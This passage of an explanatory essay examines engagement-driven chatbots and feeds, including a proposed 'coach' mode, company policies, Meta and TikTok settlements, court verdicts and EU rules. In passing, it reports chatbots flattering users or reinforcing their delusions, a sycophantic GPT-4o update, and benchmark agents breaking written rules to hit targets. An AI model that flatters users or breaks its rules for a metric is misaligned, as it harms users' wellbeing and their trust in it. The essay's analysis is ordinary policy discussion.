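Someone whom a chatbot is drawing into a delusion is also unlikely to opt in to a mode that questions the delusion, so the default mode still needs its own protections.

Other critics think companies can solve the problem through product design, without changing the training. Role menus, written instructions and break reminders are quicker to change than a training objective. Anderson and colleagues reply that a model trained for approval would keep undermining these features, and that later attempts to optimise the product might gradually weaken them. They offer no experiment comparing the two approaches.

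Results from other settings are mixed. The tutor version of GPT-4 avoided most of the harm that the plain chatbot did to pupils' exam results, but many agents in ODCV-Bench broke written rules to reach a target. A company could reasonably try the cheaper changes first if it checks whether they still work after weeks of use.

Some people inside the industry are also interested in such aims. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, takes human flourishing as a goal for AI. Anderson and colleagues see their proposal as complementing this work, which treats the relationship between a person and an AI system as part of what alignment has to get right. Their proposal is narrower and easier to test because it calls for one product feature with a stated target. The researchers' involvement in *Positive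 Alignment* doesn't commit their companies to either proposal.

### People who never chose the product

A user who selects the coach can't consent on behalf of the colleague or former partner they ask about. Anderson and colleagues therefore want limits on harm to others and tests of whether a chatbot affirms some groups of people more than others, but their proposal leaves open who sets the limits.

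Designers could ask the people affected and combine their answers. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Bakker and colleagues trained a language model to find agreement among people with different views. Participants wrote opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The model drafted statements that the group might accept, and participants rated them. A reward model learned to predict how much each person would agree with a draft, and the system used these predictions to rank the drafts by their appeal to the whole group.

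The ranking depends on how the system combines the predictions. Suppose a company is choosing between two rules for its feed, and the predicted approval of three groups is as follows:

| | Frequent users | Occasional users | People the posts are about | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 90% | 90% | 10% | 63% | 10% |
| Rule B | 60% | 60% | 50% | 57% | 50% |

Averaging leads to rule A, while prioritizing the least satisfied group leads to rule B. Someone has to choose between these methods before the vote, and that choice can decide the result.

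Participants preferred the best model's statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. When the researchers secretly built a statement from only some of the group's opinions, the people they had left out were more likely to disagree with it. So it matters whose opinions are included, and a company that consulted only its users would tend to get rules that suit them.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model to follow the result. This shows that a company can use public votes to train a model. But people voted on general principles, which they may view differently once they see the particular answers those principles produce. A company that runs such a vote can also still ignore the result.

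### What companies say and what they count

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It said that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it considers this evidence that ChatGPT is useful.

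These measures can conflict. If someone uses ChatGPT to prepare for interviews, gets a job and stops visiting, they have done what they came for but count as a lost user in the return figures. Someone who asks for reassurance every night counts as a success in the daily, weekly and monthly figures. Data on whether people achieved what they wanted would distinguish the two cases, but OpenAI didn't explain how it measures that.

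The same statement introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and promised that ChatGPT would help people think through questions like whether to leave a boyfriend instead of giving them an answer. Two months later, staff also had a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue both goals at once, but the goal for daily users was much easier for a team to work towards because it had a number and a deadline.

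Companies also publish rules for how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be engaging only as a trusted person who cares about the user's well-being would be. It accepts reliance that the user would endorse on reflection. OpenAI's Model Spec, as updated in October 2025, discourages behaviour that could isolate users or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. Both documents also restrict help with harming other people.

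The two documents have similar rules on dependence, though Anthropic's leaves more to the model's judgement about what a particular user would endorse. Neither document states how much weight user ratings carry in training, or whether return visits influence which version the company releases. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed how much such training and release decisions can matter.

Advertising gives a company a stronger reason to want long conversations. In January 2026 OpenAI announced a test of adverts in ChatGPT and said it did not optimise for time spent in the app. The following month Anthropic said Claude would remain free of adverts, partly because adverts create an incentive to keep people talking and coming back.

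Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each conversation costs the company 5 cents to run. An extra conversation loses the company 5 cents unless it makes the subscriber more likely to renew. If adverts bring in 8 cents per conversation, the company makes 3 cents on each extra one. Subscriptions therefore weaken the incentive to prolong use, but the company still gains from anything that keeps people subscribing, including dependence. Anderson and colleagues point out that charging by usage also rewards continued interaction.

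### The cost of moving first

OpenAI argues that its goals match its users', because people who get real help will want to keep subscribing. The long-term tests at Facebook and YouTube give this some support, since lower-quality content eventually led people to use them less. But this incentive protects users only from harms they notice and can escape by leaving. For example, a subscriber may stay happy for years with a chatbot that takes their side against a colleague.

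A company that limits use may also lose users to a rival that doesn't. Suppose two companies run competing apps for teenagers, and lawsuits cost any company that doesn't limit use 2 units of profit. The hypothetical profits below already account for that cost.

| | Company A's profit | Company B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither limits use | 8 | 8 |
| Only A limits use | 6 | 11 |
| Both limit use | 9 | 9 |

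Both companies would earn more if both had limits (9 each) than they do now with none (8 each). But each earns more by avoiding limits whatever the other does. It earns 11 instead of 9 if its rival has limits, and 8 instead of 6 if its rival has none, so neither wants to go first. A promise that takes effect only if the rival is also bound removes that risk.

In August 2026, Meta settled child-safety claims by American states and made some of its commitments depend on what its competitors do. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), Bansal and Hendrix report that Meta agreed to pay about $12 billion, plus roughly $5 billion more if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent restrictions for teenagers and make comparable payments. If they do, Meta will also lengthen its night-time block and tighten its daily time limit.

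The arrangement gives state officials a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying officials a bounty to impose specific rules on its competitors. A month after Meta settled, TikTok reached a similar deal with Alabama, under which it pays $116.2 million immediately and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle with it.

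Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product much weaker than Meta's. If each company negotiates its own terms, states may end up with different rules for each app, and teenagers may leave the stricter apps for the least restrictive one. Joint limits can solve the problem that the first company to restrict its app loses users to competitors, but here the companies helped write the limits, and the public had no opportunity to object.

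### What American courts have required

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta and Google responsible for harming the mental health of a young woman who says her addiction to their platforms began in childhood. The jury decided that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being, according to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026). The trial judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports. Meta appealed in July, and so did YouTube, according to ABC News.

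A verdict like this makes a company pay for a past design but doesn't specify what it should build instead. The $6 million is also tiny for Meta. In *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (2026), Jackson writes that the settlement of about $17 billion will cost the company roughly three months' profit. At that rate, Meta earns $6 million in about 45 minutes. The threat comes from the many other claims that individuals and school districts are still pursuing.

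Meta's settlement goes further, because it changes the product. It covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Shahid (2026), in *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, lists some of the terms for users under 18:

- a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can change
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m.
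- no push notifications during school hours
- the option of a feed that isn't personalised

Meta must also turn off autoplay and hide like counts by default for teenagers. Infinite scroll remains.

Most of these terms restrict how long and when teenagers can use the apps. The optional feed is the only listed term that affects how the apps choose posts. Olaizola Rosenblat, a policy adviser whom Jackson interviewed, notes that the option applies only to the home feed and that few people change their default settings. The optional feed is also chronological, which she thinks users dislike and which may not serve them better. She would have preferred a feed built from subjects and accounts that users pick.

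Enforcement looks stronger because an independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal documents, and can report concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but Meta doesn't have to follow the auditor's other recommendations. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and researchers may never see the figures.

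The settlement also has drawbacks for users. Meta must estimate everyone's age, which could mean collecting more data about adults as well as children. Keller worries about free expression too. The First Amendment, which protects speech from government interference, bars many of the laws that states have proposed, and she describes settlements as a way for governments to get results they couldn't lawfully impose.

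States have also passed laws. A 2024 California law requires platforms to get a parent's consent before showing a minor an "addictive feed", meaning one that selects posts using data about the user. Companies have challenged the law in court. Jackson reports that courts have issued mixed rulings on state laws that resemble the terms of Meta's settlement, and that a New Mexico judge has ordered Meta to make some similar changes.

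California's law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell people they are talking to an AI when this might be unclear, to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An earlier draft would also have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep chatting, but legislators removed that part. A company can comply with the final law while still training its chatbot to be as engaging as possible.

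### What European law could require

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take steps to reduce them. Platforms must also publish the main parameters of their recommender systems, which is the closest these laws come to making them disclose an objective. But the list doesn't have to include the parameters' weights, and without those an outsider can't calculate which of two posts would rank higher.

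In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. It objected to features such as infinite scroll, which it said could put people into "autopilot mode". Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 6% of the global turnover of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. ByteDance reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, so the fine could reach about $11 billion.

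On 6 November, the European Commission issued a second preliminary finding, this time about the ranking itself. According to its notice, TikTok's "For You" feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok could turn off infinite scroll and still have this problem. To fix it, the company might have to change what its recommender predicts or limit how much of one subject it shows.

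TikTok rejects both findings and still has to respond formally to the second. Earlier cases have taken a year or more. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) blames the slow pace on the law, under which regulators start from the platforms' own risk reports and then have to prove a breach without clear standards to compare a platform with. Dittmer, who draws on Amnesty International's research on TikTok, wants companies to have to show that they meet binding design standards.

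The Commission has since proposed clearer rules. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposed KIDS Act and Digital Fairness Act are the first EU legislation to use the term "addictive design" in the operative text. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission published on 11 November 2026, would ban ten deceptive designs outright, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision.

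The proposal deals with addictive features mainly by requiring services to let people turn them off. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), this would cover features that the company designed to encourage compulsive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would do so. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) notes that the proposal names autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and certain interactions with AI, so it could also apply to chatbots.

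The Commission considered requiring companies to turn such features off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, thinks the decision leaves users to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from.

The default matters a great deal if few people change it. Suppose a service has a million users and 5% of them change the setting for a feature. If the feature is on by default, 50,000 people will use the service without it, compared with 950,000 if it is off by default. But the people who turn it on might include those who find it hardest to stop, so neither default would solve the problem for them.

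An off switch also does not change the objective. Someone who turns off autoplay still sees posts in an order that the platform chose to maximise engagement. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) highlights a clause in the proposal that treats continuing to use a service as a commercial decision. This clause may eventually matter more than an off switch, because a company could then break consumer law by manipulating people into scrolling for longer, even if they never bought anything.

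The Act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force. The Commission could enforce some of them itself, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

| Measure | What it requires | Position in December 2026 |
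|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Reducing risks from design, publishing a feed's main parameters | In force, with preliminary findings against TikTok |
| Digital Fairness Act | No listed deceptive designs, an off switch for addictive features | Proposed |
| Los Angeles verdict | $6 million in damages | Appeals filed in July |
| Meta's settlement | Time limits and safer defaults for teenagers, an optional chronological feed | Agreed, with an independent auditor |
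| California's feed law | A parent's consent before minors see personalised feeds | Passed in 2024, challenged in court |
| California's chatbot law | Notices, break reminders and a suicide-prevention procedure | In force since January 2026 |

### Could a law set the target?

None of these measures specifies what a company's system must maximise. A legislature could require feeds to maximise users' well-being, but it would have to choose one metric of well-being for millions of people who disagree about it. Companies would optimise for that metric, with the usual risk that it would stop reflecting what people cared about. In the United States, a law that dictated how platforms rank lawful speech would probably also conflict with the First Amendment.

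Disclosure requires less agreement about what the objective should be. Anderson and colleagues want companies to state the objective of each chatbot mode, such as engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes. They also want companies to rerun the same tests after each major update and publish how often the model agrees or disagrees with users. Readers could then check the model's behaviour against its stated objective.

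Regulators could also enforce a public statement of this kind without a new law on objectives, because consumer law in many countries already forbids misleading claims. If a company advertised a coach mode that reduced regret but chose each new version by how many users came back, a regulator could treat the advertisement as false. The regulator would need access to the company's records to see how it chose each version. Meta's settlement shows that a company can be made to give an outside auditor that kind of access.

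To be useful, the disclosure would have to list the signals used in training, their weights, and the metrics used to decide whether to launch. Daily return visits, for example, seem to have contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the flattering GPT-4o update, although the company's public accounts don't list them among the reward signals. An auditor who read only the training objective would have missed this.
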